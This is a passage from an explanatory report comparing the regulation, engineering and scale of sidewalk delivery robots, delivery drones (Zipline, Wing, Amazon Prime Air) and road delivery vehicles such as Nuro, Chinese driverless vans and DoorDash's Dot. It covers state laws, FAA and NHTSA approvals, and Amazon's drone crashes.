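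Virginia's mixed rule has confused the people who apply it. The Code of Virginia's *Use of roller skates and skateboards on sidewalks and shared-use paths* still lets a county ban robots from designated sidewalks. But Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington* (2026) tells residents that the county has "no regulatory control" over robots and may not prohibit them, though it could keep them away from places such as hospitals and firehouses. Most likely, a county may close particular sidewalks to robots but not all of them at once. Arlington published this guidance as Avride prepared to map sidewalks there with one or two robots in April 2026.

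Maryland requires operators to do more before deploying robots. At least 30 days ahead, they must notify every county and municipality they plan to enter and file an emergency response plan with the state, according to the Maryland Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices*. The plan has to address whether robots stop for emergency vehicles, follow a police officer's hand signals and cope with construction zones, and how someone can disable one. These are sensible questions, given that a Serve robot has obstructed a fire truck in West Hollywood. However, operators answer them themselves, and the state's list does not mention a road test.

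The department's list has only four plans, two from Starship and two from Kiwibot, all for university campuses. The paperwork probably doesn't explain the small number, since a plan and a letter take little work to prepare. At the time, both companies were also expanding on campuses in other states.

In 2026, two states reconsidered whether local governments could ban delivery robots. Louisiana had let them prohibit robots in the interest of public safety. The Louisiana Legislature's *ACT 437 (HB 606)* (2026), which the governor signed on May 29, replaced that power with the power to regulate robots. Tennessee's bill originally made nearly the same change, which would have removed Knoxville's authority to ban sidewalk robots, as it had already done. A Senate amendment restored the power to ban, according to LegiList. The law took effect on July 1 and also lets robots travel at up to 20 mph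 outside pedestrian areas, according to PolicyRisk's *Tennessee SB 1625*.

### Kentucky's bill and the number of states

Kentucky's bill would have left cities with less power than West Virginia does. Representative C. Lewis introduced it on February 25, 2026. The Kentucky General Assembly's *AN ACT relating to personal delivery devices* (2026) would have allowed robots of up to 500 pounds, at 10 mph in pedestrian areas and 20 mph elsewhere, with the usual $100,000 of insurance. Local governments could not have imposed a tax, a fee or "any other requirement". The bill shares some unusual wording with Tennessee's, including an exemption from any pedestrian or bicycle rule that would place an "unreasonable burden" on a robot's operation, so the two probably have a common source.

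The bill went to the House Transportation Committee on March 4 and had gone no further by April 13, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 741* (2026). The session ended that week. In August a DoorDash representative told a legislative committee that the company wanted to bring delivery robots and drones to Kentucky, according to WKYT's *Kentucky lawmakers discuss delivery robots coming to the commonwealth* (2026). Committee member Anne Gay Donworth replied that she had nearly hit a robot near the University of Kentucky while turning right on red, even though its flag made it easy to see.

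Her story also shows that robots were running in Kentucky without a statewide law. By September 2021, legislators in 27 states had introduced 32 robot bills, and 21 states had passed laws, according to Planetizen's *Are Robots Coming to a Sidewalk Near You?* (2021). Supply Chain Dive counted at least 23 states with laws at the end of 2022, and Serve now says the number is more than 25. Most of the growth came in the first four years. The total depends on what counts as a law, because some statutes cover only certain robots or roads.

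Passing a law has not reliably brought robots to a state. Pennsylvania adopted some of the country's most generous limits in 2020, and Kiwibot then tried its robots in a Pittsburgh neighborhood for several months in 2021. They made 972 simulated deliveries and four real ones. Cracked sidewalks and overgrown trees stopped them, and the company decided against a service there. Amazon began testing Scout in Washington before that state had a law. A law seems to matter most when a company wants to expand from a few robots to hundreds, because investors and insurers then want to know that the business is legal.

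### One rule for a state or many

Companies want statewide rules mainly to get a single market. If a state sets one weight limit, a firm can sell one robot design in every city there. If limits vary by city, it has to check each one and perhaps build several models. Ritukar Vijay, the chief executive of Ottonomy, another robot maker, told Supply Chain Dive that getting the states to agree would be "a nightmare". Local variation makes the problem worse. Companies also want predictable rules, because one that has mapped a town and hired staff there can lose both to a single council vote. Clemens, who writes for a technology think tank, wants Congress to set national baseline standards.

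Opponents object first to the lack of a trial. Virginia opened every sidewalk to robots when sidewalk delivery was still an experiment, and in 2020 a Teamsters representative in Kansas complained that a similar bill required too little testing. That bill, which lawmakers and lobbyists said Amazon had helped draft, would also have barred cities from making their own rules. Officials in Kansas City, Kansas, protested that companies would use public sidewalks without paying for them. The bill failed, and two years later Governor Laura Kelly vetoed another because it left liability coverage and enforcement unclear.

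The second objection is that statewide permission produces little information. The robot provisions in Virginia and West Virginia do not require operators to report collisions, complaints or fleet size, so legislators who later want to tighten or loosen a limit have mostly anecdotes to rely on. Cities can require such data through permits, as Chicago does in its pilot. Clemens himself argues that states need evidence from real streets and should revise their rules as they learn. His model is Beijing, which set up a 225-square-kilometer pilot zone and wrote detailed testing standards. That is closer to a city trial than to Virginia's approach, so his evidence supports limited pilots at least as well as uniform rules.

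Local control has its own risks for the public. The National Association of City Transportation Officials holds that sidewalk robots should be severely restricted "if not banned outright", according to Axios, and a council that shares this view may never allow a trial. But local power has not usually led to bans. In Tennessee, where cities could ban robots throughout, Memphis agreed on routes and safety terms with FedEx.

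A state can resolve much of the dispute by separating rules about the robot from rules about where and when it operates. The state should set weight limits and requirements for brakes and lights, because different rules in each town would force a company to redesign its robots. Companies can easily obey a street closure or a curfew. Starship's robots already follow a map of permitted sidewalks and crossings, so the company can close a street to them by editing the map. Negotiations with the bills' backers gave North Carolina's cities the power to prohibit robots and let Virginia's counties keep a narrower power, and both states still passed statewide laws. West Virginia gave up local control over hours and zones, the rules that are easiest for companies to follow and that cities are best placed to judge.

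## Delivery drones from Zipline, Wing and Amazon

Virginia allowed delivery robots on its sidewalks by amending its motor vehicle code. No state could do the same for drones, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the country's airspace and certifies drone companies much as it certifies small airlines. Nevertheless, the American drone company Zipline began flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in October 2016, more than a year before Starship's first paid service in Milton Keynes. Drone delivery came later to the United States, partly because of the law and partly because drones are hard to build.

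### Staying in the air

A sidewalk robot needs almost no energy to stand still. A hovering drone has to push air downward the whole time, and the least power this takes is

P = √(W³ ÷ 2ρA)

where W is the drone's weight in newtons, ρ is the density of air (about 1.2 kg/m³) and A is the area its propellers sweep. Amazon's current drone, the MK30, weighs more than 80 pounds (36 kg), according to DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions*. If its six propellers sweep 1.5 square meters, which is a guess, it needs at least 3.5 kW to hover, and perhaps 6 kW after losses in the motors and propellers. At that rate, 0.1 kWh, which is enough for a typical Starship delivery, keeps the drone up for one minute.

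A bigger battery makes a drone heavier, and the power needed to hover rises faster than weight. If 8 kg of the MK30's 36 kg is battery, doubling the battery brings the drone to 44 kg and raises its hovering power by 35%, so it can hover only 48% longer on twice the energy. A heavier battery also leaves less weight for cargo. The MK30 carries 5 pounds (2.3 kg), about 6% of its own mass, while even the heavier version of Starship's robot carries 28%.

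Wings solve much of the problem, since a moving wing holds an aircraft up with a fraction of the power that hovering takes. Amazon's MK30 has wings and hovers only near the ground. It reaches customers within 7.5 miles (12 km) at up to 67 mph (108 km/h), according to DroneDJ (2025). Zipline's original aircraft flew like a small airplane and could not hover, so it dropped parcels by parachute. Few homes can set aside ground for parachute drops, as a hospital can.

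### Other aircraft and people below

The drone also has to avoid aircraft whose pilots may not know it is there. If an MK30 at full speed meets a light airplane flying head-on at 120 mph, they approach each other at about 84 meters per second. To have twenty seconds of warning, the drone must detect the airplane 1.7 km away, about 30 times the distance at which a sidewalk robot must detect a car before crossing a two-lane road.

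In a letter to Congress, the FAA (2023) described combining cameras and radar, on the drone and on the ground, with radio signals in which aircraft broadcast their position. Operators had to combine several of these methods because none was sufficient alone. For example, many small aircraft don't broadcast their position.

A drone can also hit one object while avoiding another. In a February 2025 test, Amazon placed a cart in the delivery area and an employee flew a second drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, as designed, but hit the cart. It then rose without a command, began to oscillate and crashed, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025), which investigates American aviation accidents.

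Delivering the parcel is the other difficult moment. Wing, the drone company owned by Google's parent, lowers it on a line. Amazon's older MK27 landed in the yard and had enclosed propellers to protect people, while the MK30 drops parcels from about 13 feet (4 m), according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). A 5-pound parcel dropped from that height lands at about 32 km/h with 88 J of kinetic energy, more than a sidewalk robot has at walking pace, so the drone has to make sure nobody is underneath.

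### Permission to fly in the United States

The FAA told Congress that companies had to use Part 135, a set of rules originally written for charter airlines and air taxis, to deliver other people's goods for pay beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA's small-drone rule, Part 107, dates from 2016. It covers drones of up to 55 pounds, and a 2021 amendment allowed some flights over people, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Amazon's MK30 is over the weight limit. Part 107 also normally requires the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight, which limits flights to perhaps half a mile.

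A Part 135 applicant goes through five phases, during which the FAA reviews its manuals and training and the applicant demonstrates that it can operate as they describe. The FAA guide *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* lists four kinds of certificate. The narrowest allows a single pilot. The standard one sets no limit on the size of the operation, but the company still needs authorization for each type of flight. The company also needs exemptions from rules that make no sense for a drone, such as the requirement for a two-way radio on board.

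The drone itself also needs approval. Operators have relied on a special exemption, but the FAA wants to replace it with type certificates, the design approvals it issues for ordinary aircraft.

The next step is an environmental review of the place where the company wants to fly. The FAA has completed more than 20 assessments of individual delivery proposals, and each found no significant impact, but a review can still require the company to cut its daily flights or move its base away from homes and schools. The company must also comply with local zoning, so a city has some say over where the drones take off. Finally, the operator needs permission to use the airspace and an exemption or waiver to fly beyond the pilot's line of sight.

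Certification took years, and companies did not finish in the order they started. Wing got a single-pilot certificate in April 2019. Amazon had applied before the parcel carrier UPS, according to Supply Chain Dive, but UPS got the first standard certificate that autumn while the FAA was still asking Amazon for more information. Wing received its standard certificate in October 2019, Amazon in August 2020 and Zipline in June 2022.

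### What Part 108 would change

Part 108 is a proposed rule that would let certain low-altitude drones fly beyond their operators' sight without waivers or exemptions, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2025). The Department of Transportation unveiled it in August 2025. It would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg) with cargo and flying up to 400 feet above the ground, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). A companion rule, Part 146, would cover firms that sell services such as drone traffic management.

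Under the rule, companies would still need an FAA permit or certificate, so drones would remain more heavily regulated than Virginia's robots. Stricter regulation is easy to justify for drones this large. A 600 kg drone that fell from 400 feet would hit the ground with about 700,000 J of kinetic energy (ignoring air resistance), roughly as much as a three-tonne van at 80 km/h.

The FAA's Part 108 rule was still not final in December 2026. In 2024, Congress had told the agency to propose a rule within four months and finish it 16 months after that. The FAA published its proposal almost 11 months late, which moved the final deadline to December 7, 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations had been examining the text since July 10 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*) and had not finished when the deadline passed (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional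 Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

The main dispute is over whether drones or crewed aircraft must give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to yield to a drone. The exceptions include aircraft near airports and over the most densely populated areas. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants drones to be able to detect and avoid every aircraft, including those without a transmitter. The FAA reopened public comments on this in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance.

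Drone companies are more concerned about the delay. Their trade association, AUVSI, complained in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that the patchwork of waivers had limited their scale. This is probably true for small firms, but Amazon has the lawyers and budget to get each site approved separately, and it planned to increase the number of towns it serves sixfold in 2026 without the new rule.

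### Three companies

| | Zipline | Wing | Amazon Prime Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public showing | 2016 | 2014 | December 2013 |
| First regular service | October 2016, Rwanda | 2019 | Late 2022, California and Texas |
| Standard US certificate | June 2022 | October 2019 | August 2020 |
| Operating envelope | Up to 26 miles round trip from its first certified US base | Home delivery of food and nonprescription medicine | Within 7.5 miles, up to 5 lb |
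| US scale and year | North Carolina, 2023 | Parts of Virginia and Texas, 2023 | 11 sites in seven states, August 2026 |

Zipline's US base was in Kannapolis, North Carolina, and FreightWaves' *FAA certification puts drone firm Zipline in league of its own* described Zipline's flights as the longest commercial drone deliveries in the country. The FAA's letter to Congress gives August 2020 as the start of Amazon's commercial operations, but this is probably the date of its certificate, because Amazon did not deliver to ordinary customers until late 2022.

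When Jeff Bezos unveiled Amazon's drone program on television in 2013, he thought it was at least four or five years away, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon finally set to deliver on its 13-year-old drone promise*. Amazon missed the later of those dates by four years, but the program has grown quickly since then. Greenawalt (2026), in *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*, wrote on the company's website in August that Amazon had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages by drone that year and planned to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of 2026. It had also begun flying in Darlington, England.

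*Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026) reports that by November Amazon claimed nearly 6,000 drone deliveries a day. Even if Amazon had doubled its August count of 11 sites by then, each would have averaged about 270 a day, compared with about 25 per location for Starship in 2025. Amazon's target of 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030, reported in Transport Topics' *FAA Probes Amazon Drone Crashes Near Phoenix*, would take about 230 times its present daily rate.

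### Amazon's crashes

On December 16, 2024, an MK30 dropped a test package at Amazon's range in Pendleton, Oregon, climbed to 217 feet and cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet, according to DroneXL (2025). Both had received false altitude readings from their lidar, and the software shut off the motors as if the drones had landed. If the higher drone weighed 36 kg, it fell with about 23,000 J of energy, five times as much as the 10 kg drone in the earlier comparison. Nobody was hurt, because Amazon was testing in a rural area.

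The NTSB blamed an incorrect altitude reading caused by a recent software update, according to its record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. The update had made the lidar more sensitive, and it was raining. The older MK27 had a safeguard called squat switches, metal prongs that press in when the drone touches the ground. Futurism's *Droning On*, citing Bloomberg's source, reported that the MK27's software originally registered a landing only when two of its three sensors agreed.

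This kind of vote works well when sensors fail independently. If each one falsely indicated a landing once in 1,000 flights, two or more would do so on the same flight only about three times in a million. But rain can cause false readings from two lidars at once, so the switches were the most valuable sensors because they work by touch. Amazon removed them from the MK30, possibly because that model no longer lands in yards.

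Amazon paused its drone deliveries in Arizona and Texas in January 2025. It said publicly that dust near Phoenix could interfere with the drones' altitude sensors. The FAA approved changes to the sensors on March 12, and flights resumed. A sidewalk robot company can usually change its sensors without regulatory approval.

On October 1, 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that the crane had been standing for almost two hours. Its operator was still examining the damage from the first drone when the second hit the boom, at an estimated height of 150 to 165 feet. One drone caught fire on the ground. Amazon paused deliveries in Arizona and resumed them two days after the crash, as *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson,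 2025) had reported it would.

The crane strikes matter more than the test crashes because these drones were making real deliveries. Both failed to detect a large, stationary object that people on the ground could clearly see, and the second drone apparently received no warning after the first collision. AOPA cited the collisions in its objections to Part 108 and said they pointed to "a systemic problem". The group has a commercial and political interest in keeping drones out of its members' way, but its point here is hard to dispute. It is normal for a crane to appear overnight, and a sidewalk robot would stop if it encountered one.

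Wires are also a recurring hazard. Soon after the crane strikes, an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas. The FAA investigated, but the NTSB declined to because the event fell below its threshold, according to FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. On November 20, 2026, another MK30 struck a fiber-optic cable while climbing away from a delivery in Huntington Woods, a Detroit suburb. It lost a propeller and crashed onto a neighbor's roof, and the power company had to cut electricity to the home so the drone could be removed, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*. Amazon said nobody was hurt and called such incidents extremely rare. The FAA opened another investigation.

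### Did regulation or engineering cause the delay?

Zipline's experience in Rwanda is the best evidence that regulation held drones back. Zipline was delivering blood to hospitals there in 2016, when Starship was still running tests, but it did not get its standard American certificate until June 2022. It began the process during an FAA pilot program that ended in 2020, so certification took at least a year and a half.

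Delivery was also an easier problem in Rwanda. The government was both regulator and customer, so it could approve the flights and buy the service in one decision. Hospitals could provide a clear place for parachutes to land, and blood is valuable enough to justify an expensive flight. The UPS Foundation helped fund the work, according to a UPS executive in Robotics 24/7's *UPS receives FAA Part 135 Standard certification to operate drones*. A strict test of paid deliveries to the public could exclude Zipline's first flights for these reasons, but they were regular deliveries of real cargo with nobody traveling alongside, so they contradict the claim that sidewalk robots came first worldwide.

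The claim that sidewalk robots reached the market sooner than drones holds up somewhat better in the United States. Starship reached George Mason University in 2019, the same year Wing began delivering to homes in Christiansburg, Virginia. The robots therefore led by only months, though Wing's service was tiny. Early drone operators could also rely on visual observers, people posted on the ground to watch the sky, much as robot operators could have an employee walk beside a robot. In 2023 the FAA was still working to expand drone deliveries without these observers.

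Amazon's delay looks more like an engineering problem than a regulatory one. The company had a standard certificate in August 2020 but took about two more years to reach customers, then replaced its drone. The new model crashed twice in a month because of Amazon's own software and sensor choices. Looser rules would have let Amazon start sooner, but the drones that lost power at 200 feet might then have been flying over houses.

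The two causes, regulation and engineering difficulty, are also hard to separate because both stem from the danger that a failure can drop a heavy machine onto someone. Sidewalk robots avoid both problems because they can stop when something fails. This mostly gained them delivery volume. Starship had made 7.1 million deliveries by the end of 2024, just after Amazon put its MK30 drone into service. But at its November 2026 rate, Amazon would make 2.2 million drone deliveries in a year, close to Starship's 2.5 million in 2025.

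### Reach

The MK30's 7.5-mile delivery radius covers 177 square miles, about 36 times the area a sidewalk robot covers within 2 km of a shop. At full speed the MK30 can reach the edge of that area in less than seven minutes, while a robot at 6 km/h would need two hours. But Amazon says most drone orders arrive about an hour after checkout, with the fastest taking 30 minutes, so customers spend most of that time waiting for workers to pick and pack the order and for a drone to become free. A robot is just as quick when the restaurant is half a mile away.

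Drones can also deliver where there are no sidewalks, flying over rivers, highways and rural roads. A sidewalk robot would need three and a half hours to reach a customer 13 miles away, the limit of Zipline's 26-mile round trip. Drones also drop the package, so customers don't have to come out and open a lid, a requirement that may have hurt Scout, Amazon's abandoned sidewalk robot.

Some homes in range can't use the service because the drone needs a clear place to drop a parcel, and the Michigan crash shows how a wire can make a site unsuitable. Amazon says some addresses in the areas it serves are ineligible. Apartment residents without a yard are better served by a robot at the front door. The drone can carry 5 pounds, slightly more than the weight of a half-gallon of milk, and the robot can carry more than four times as much. Amazon says more than 60% of its most frequently bought items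 are light and small enough to fly. Drone delivery is free for Prime members on orders of at least $50 and costs them $2.99 on smaller ones, but these prices are a poor guide to what a flight costs Amazon.

Bad weather is more dangerous for drones than for sidewalk robots, because a robot that gets lost in snow can wait for help. In the Oregon crashes, rain contributed to a failure that left no time for anyone to intervene.

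Noise may limit drones more than range does. Amazon says the MK30 is half as loud as its earlier drones, and said in 2025 that it had received no noise complaints about the new model. After the Michigan crash, IBTimes UK's *'Worse Than Leaf Blowers'* (2026) reported renewed complaints from residents. Busy bases make the noise worse. If 11 sites handled 6,000 deliveries over a twelve-hour day, each would average one takeoff or landing every 40 seconds. The FAA can cap daily flights to reduce noise, and it advises operators to respond to complaints even when the noise is legally insignificant.

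## Road delivery by Nuro, Chinese vans and DoorDash's Dot

Electric road vehicles are quieter than drones and can carry far more, but they have to drive among cars. Nuro, a California company founded in 2016 by two former Google engineers, tried to make this easier with a small vehicle that carries only goods. It has no seats or steering wheel, and no occupants to protect in a crash.

In December 2018 Nuro began testing grocery deliveries from a Kroger supermarket in Scottsdale, Arizona, with a driverless vehicle called the R1. Starship had started its paid service in Milton Keynes earlier that year, so road delivery began only months after sidewalk delivery. But the Scottsdale test involved only one store, and Nuro's deliveries never grew as Starship's did.

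### The federal exemption

The R1 met federal safety standards, so it had mirrors and a windshield, though nobody on board used them. Nuro asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets those standards, for permission to leave the mirrors and windshield out of its next model, the R2. NHTSA agreed in *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020).

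The R2 was already in a lightly regulated class, low-speed vehicles, which have four wheels, a top speed between 20 and 25 mph and a gross weight under 3,000 pounds (1,361 kg). NHTSA created the class in 1998 for golf-cart-sized cars and applies only one safety standard to it. The exemption waived three parts of that standard.

| Requirement | Purpose in a car | Nuro's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors | Show the driver what is behind | Software uses cameras, and mirrors stick out and can hit pedestrians |
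| Windshield of approved glass | Keeps occupants inside and lets the driver see | Rigid glass gets in the way of a soft, crumpling front |
| Backup camera image that switches off after reversing | Avoids distracting the driver | Software can watch all its cameras at once |

Nuro did not need the exemption to run a driverless vehicle, because federal standards did not cover how well software drives or require low-speed vehicles to have manual controls. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, argued that Nuro should have to show that its software would react as well as a person using mirrors. NHTSA replied that the law required it to compare an R2 without mirrors to an R2 with them, and both would have the same software. This reading of the law is sound, but it means the agency approved the vehicle without assessing its driving.

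NHTSA let Nuro build up to 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period and 5,000 over the two years of the exemption, which ended in February 2022. Nuro had to keep ownership of the vehicles, so it could not sell them to a grocer. It had to be able to order the whole fleet to stop. It had to report any crash within 24 hours and send detailed data within another week. Every 90 days it had to report the miles driven by software and by remote operators, any traffic violations, and every time a remote operator took over. The reporting terms applied for as long as the vehicles were in use, even after the exemption ended.

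The cap of 5,000 was larger than Starship's robot fleet today, and Nuro never came close to it. The two-year limit may have been a bigger problem, because it gave manufacturers little time to recover the cost of a factory. NHTSA has since started to change the standards themselves. In 2026 it proposed dropping the gear display requirement for automated vehicles without manual controls and adapting its rules on windshield wiping and defrosting, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026).

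### California's permits and the turn to licensing

Federal approval covered the vehicle's design, but Nuro also needed permission from California to drive it there. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its final rules for light delivery vehicles in December 2019 (Streetsblog California, 2019). The rules did not limit how many vehicles one remote operator could manage.

In April 2020 the California DMV let Nuro test on certain public roads without a driver, according to The Truth About Cars' *California Greenlights Autonomous Delivery Vehicles for Public Roads* (2020). Only Waymo already had such a permit. Nuro's vehicles could drive at up to 25 mph, in fair weather, on streets with a speed limit of 35 mph or less, techyes reported. That December the DMV gave Nuro its first permit for commercial driverless service. To get one, a company must certify that it has tested the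 vehicle and is satisfied that the vehicle is safe.

| Approval | Starting point | Granted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal exemption | Petition, October 2018 | February 2020 | Almost 16 months |
| California driverless testing | Final rules, December 2019 | April 2020 | About 4 months |
| California commercial service | Testing permit, April 2020 | December 2020 | About 8 months |

The whole process took 26 months from the federal petition. FreightWaves' *U.S. DOT green lights Nuro with first ever autonomous vehicle exemption* reports three years of discussion before the federal decision alone. A sidewalk robot company entering Virginia in 2017 needed no approvals, so the usual account of why the robots came first is correct on this point.

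Nuro had its permits by the end of 2020, but its deliveries did not grow beyond pilots such as the one from a single Domino's store in Houston. After two rounds of layoffs, the company announced in 2024 that it would license its driving software to carmakers and ride-hailing firms. In July 2025 Uber and the carmaker Lucid agreed to use the software in at least 20,000 robotaxis over six years.

This change made commercial sense. A driverless delivery vehicle has to handle most of the traffic that a robotaxi does, so its software costs nearly as much to develop, but a passenger pays more for a ride than a grocer pays for a delivery. Sidewalk robot companies don't have the same incentive, because their software is of little use for driving a taxi.

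### The Chinese fleets

Driverless vans in China now far outnumber the sidewalk robots of the leading Western companies. China had 47,000 of the vans in the first quarter of 2026, up from about 10,000 in 2024, according to trade association figures published by BCCCI (2026). Zelos had 25,000 and Neolix had 17,000. Starship and Serve have about 5,000 robots between them. CNMRA reported that Coco was aiming for at least 10,000 by the end of 2026, which would bring the three companies' total to about a third of the number of vans China had in the first quarter.

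Small robots entered regular service early, but the vans had overtaken them in scale by 2024, so the claim that small robots scale first is wrong. Zelos grew from 200 vans in 2023 to 2,000 in 2024 and 20,000 in early 2026, according to KrASIA's *Zelos achieves RMB 10 billion valuation after new fundraise*. Part of the last increase came from a merger with the fleet of Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics arm.

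The vans' costs help explain their growth. KrASIA reports that courier franchisees spend about RMB 2,000 to 3,000 ($280 to $420) a month on each van, and that the cost per parcel has fallen from RMB 0.2 to RMB 0.1, or 1.4 US cents. At RMB 0.1 per parcel, a van costing RMB 2,500 a month must carry

2,500 ÷ 0.1 = 25,000 parcels a month,

or more than 800 a day. If it stopped for two minutes at each customer's door, 800 parcels would take almost 27 hours. The vans must therefore unload in bulk, at shops, lockers or courier stations, and someone else covers the remaining distance to the customer.

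A sidewalk robot takes one order to one customer, while the vans replace a driver who moves hundreds of parcels between a depot and a neighborhood. Some vans make no last-mile deliveries. In Singapore, the grocer FairPrice is adding nearly 30 Zelos vans to move stock between its distribution centers, according to Computer Weekly. Sidewalk robots are arguably still the larger fleet delivering to customers' doors. But the vans may have automated the more profitable part of the trip, since parcel carriers already save money by delivering to lockers instead of homes.

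A van costs the franchisee $280 to $420 a month, or $9 to $14 a day, which is less than the $17 a day estimated earlier for a Starship robot. The comparison is rough, because investor-funded vehicle makers can set low prices and wages in China are lower. Even so, it shows that a vehicle gains little from being small if it carries only one order at a time.

More than half of Neolix's sales come from outside the parcel firms, in groceries, fresh food, pharmacies and deliveries between businesses, according to EVMagz. Another Chinese company, Minieye, has delivery vans in 18 cities and agreed in July 2026 to work with the ride-hailing company DiDi's delivery service, All About Industries reported. Both Neolix and Minieye say their latest vans do not need detailed maps like Starship's, which makes it cheaper to enter a new city.

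Van companies in China depend on city governments for permission much as sidewalk robot companies do in the United States, but more than 100 Chinese cities allow the vans on public roads. That is an average of at most 470 vans per city, though Neolix has more than 1,200 in Qingdao alone. Local officials' willingness seems to have mattered more than how simple the rules were. Neolix also has approval for driverless operation in the United Arab Emirates. AutoTechInsight's *Neolix eyes European retail market with autonomous delivery vehicle* put the company's total at over 21,000 vans in more than 15 countries.

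Most of these numbers come from the industry, and a count of vans deployed may include some that are parked, so distance driven is one check. Awan (2026) reported in *Neolix sets robovan test miles record* that Neolix's fleet had driven 100 million km by February 2026. That is about five times what Starship's robots have driven since 2018, but only about 5,900 km for each of Neolix's 17,000 vans. A van driving 50 km a day would cover that in four months. This fits a fleet of mostly new vans, but also an older fleet that is often idle.

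Soochow Securities, a Chinese broker, expects more than 100,000 vans by the end of 2026. To reach that number, the industry would have to add almost 6,000 a month after March, more than twice its average pace since the end of 2024.

### Dot, between the sidewalk and the road

DoorDash, the largest American food delivery app, unveiled its own robot, Dot, on September 30, 2025. Dot is designed to use roads, bike lanes, sidewalks and driveways (DoorDash, 2025). It weighs 350 pounds (159 kg), carries up to 30 pounds (14 kg), or six large pizzas, and has a top speed of 20 mph (32 km/h). It is nearly five feet tall, which its makers hope will discourage people from tampering with it (Fortune, 2025).

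Dot's speed gives it a much larger market than a sidewalk robot has. It can cover four miles in 12 minutes, while a Starship robot would take an hour. A four-mile radius covers about ten times the area of the 2 km radius that a sidewalk robot serves around a shop. In *Building the Future of Autonomous Delivery*, a presentation to Kentucky legislators, DoorDash assigned sidewalk robots to trips of under two miles in dense areas, Dot to trips of up to five miles, and drones to orders under 5 pounds that customers want sooner.

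| Place | Legal basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe and Mesa, Arizona | State device law | Early access program since the launch |
| Fremont, California | City permit until March 2027 | First delivery in March 2026 |
| Salt Lake City, Utah | Probably the state's 2020 device law | Tests in rain and snow, no orders yet |
| Louisiana, North Carolina, Tennessee | State laws of 2026 | Legal |

Dot's legal status depends on where it travels and how fast. Arizona Revised Statutes' *Areas of operation; speed limits* (2020) allows delivery devices to travel at 12 mph in pedestrian areas and 20 mph at the side of a road elsewhere. Cities may lower the pedestrian limit to as little as 7 mph. Under Arizona Revised Statutes' *Applicability of laws to personal delivery devices* (2020), a device that follows these rules "is not a vehicle". Before September 2020, Arizona's law covered only devices under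 200 pounds with a top speed of 7 mph, according to an Arizona State Senate summary, so Dot would have been too heavy and too fast.

Louisiana and Tennessee treat such a device like a pedestrian or a cyclist. In Tennessee it follows pedestrian rules in pedestrian areas and bicycle rules elsewhere. It is barred from some places, including roads with speed limits above 45 mph (BillTrack50, 2026). DoorDash lobbied for these laws, and in its Kentucky slides it says that it "passed legislation" in Louisiana, North Carolina and Tennessee in 2026.

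DoorDash has proposed different insurance terms in different states. In Kentucky it proposed at least $100,000 of insurance per company. In New Mexico it gave legislators a model law and suggested $100,000 per robot, as Montaño (2026) reported in *DoorDash is laying the groundwork to bring autonomous deliveries to NM*. A company with 30 robots would need $3 million of coverage under the New Mexico version.

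Fremont relied on an encroachment permit, the kind cities use for activities that occupy public streets. DoorDash delivered its first order there to the mayor (DoorDash, 2026). According to Orosa's *DoorDash Debuts Delivery Robot 'Dot' in Fremont With Phased Rollout*, the service was to begin with three robots, each with a human chaperone, and could later grow to 30. Because they had chaperones, the robots were not yet in service in the sense used for Starship.

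DoorDash does not seem to publish Dot's delivery numbers. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Robot in your bike lane?* (2026) reported that the company told Salt Lake City officials Dot's work in Arizona had saved 11,252 gallons of gasoline that couriers' cars would have burned. At 25 miles per gallon, that is about 280,000 miles. If each delivery replaced six miles of driving, which is a guess, Dot had made around 47,000 deliveries, about as many as Starship makes in a week.

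A DoorDash manager told the same officials that Dot would leave couriers the more lucrative orders and take the ones they usually decline. Customers get their tip back when Dot delivers. This makes robot delivery cheaper for them at no cost to DoorDash, but couriers lose the tip on any order they would have accepted.

### What changes when a robot leaves the sidewalk

A robot needs much more room to stop on a road. The table uses the same half-second delay and firm braking as before, and braking at 1 m/s² on ice. The last row uses the heaviest vehicle that NHTSA's low-speed class allows.

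| Machine | Speed | Kinetic energy | Stopping distance, dry | Stopping distance, ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starship robot, 36 kg | 6 km/h | 50 J | 1.1 m | 2.2 m |
| Dot, 159 kg | 10 mph | 1,600 J | 4.2 m | 12 m |
| Dot, 159 kg | 20 mph | 6,300 J | 12.5 m | 44 m |
| Low-speed vehicle, 1,361 kg | 25 mph | 85,000 J | 18 m | 68 m |

In its slides, DoorDash compares Dot to "a cautious cyclist". A cyclist and bicycle weighing 90 kg together would have 3,600 J of kinetic energy at 20 mph, a little over half as much as Dot. On ice, Dot would need about 44 m to stop from full speed, which is why DoorDash is testing in Salt Lake City's winter before it offers deliveries there. Dot has to slow down on icy streets, where it loses much of its advantage over a sidewalk robot.

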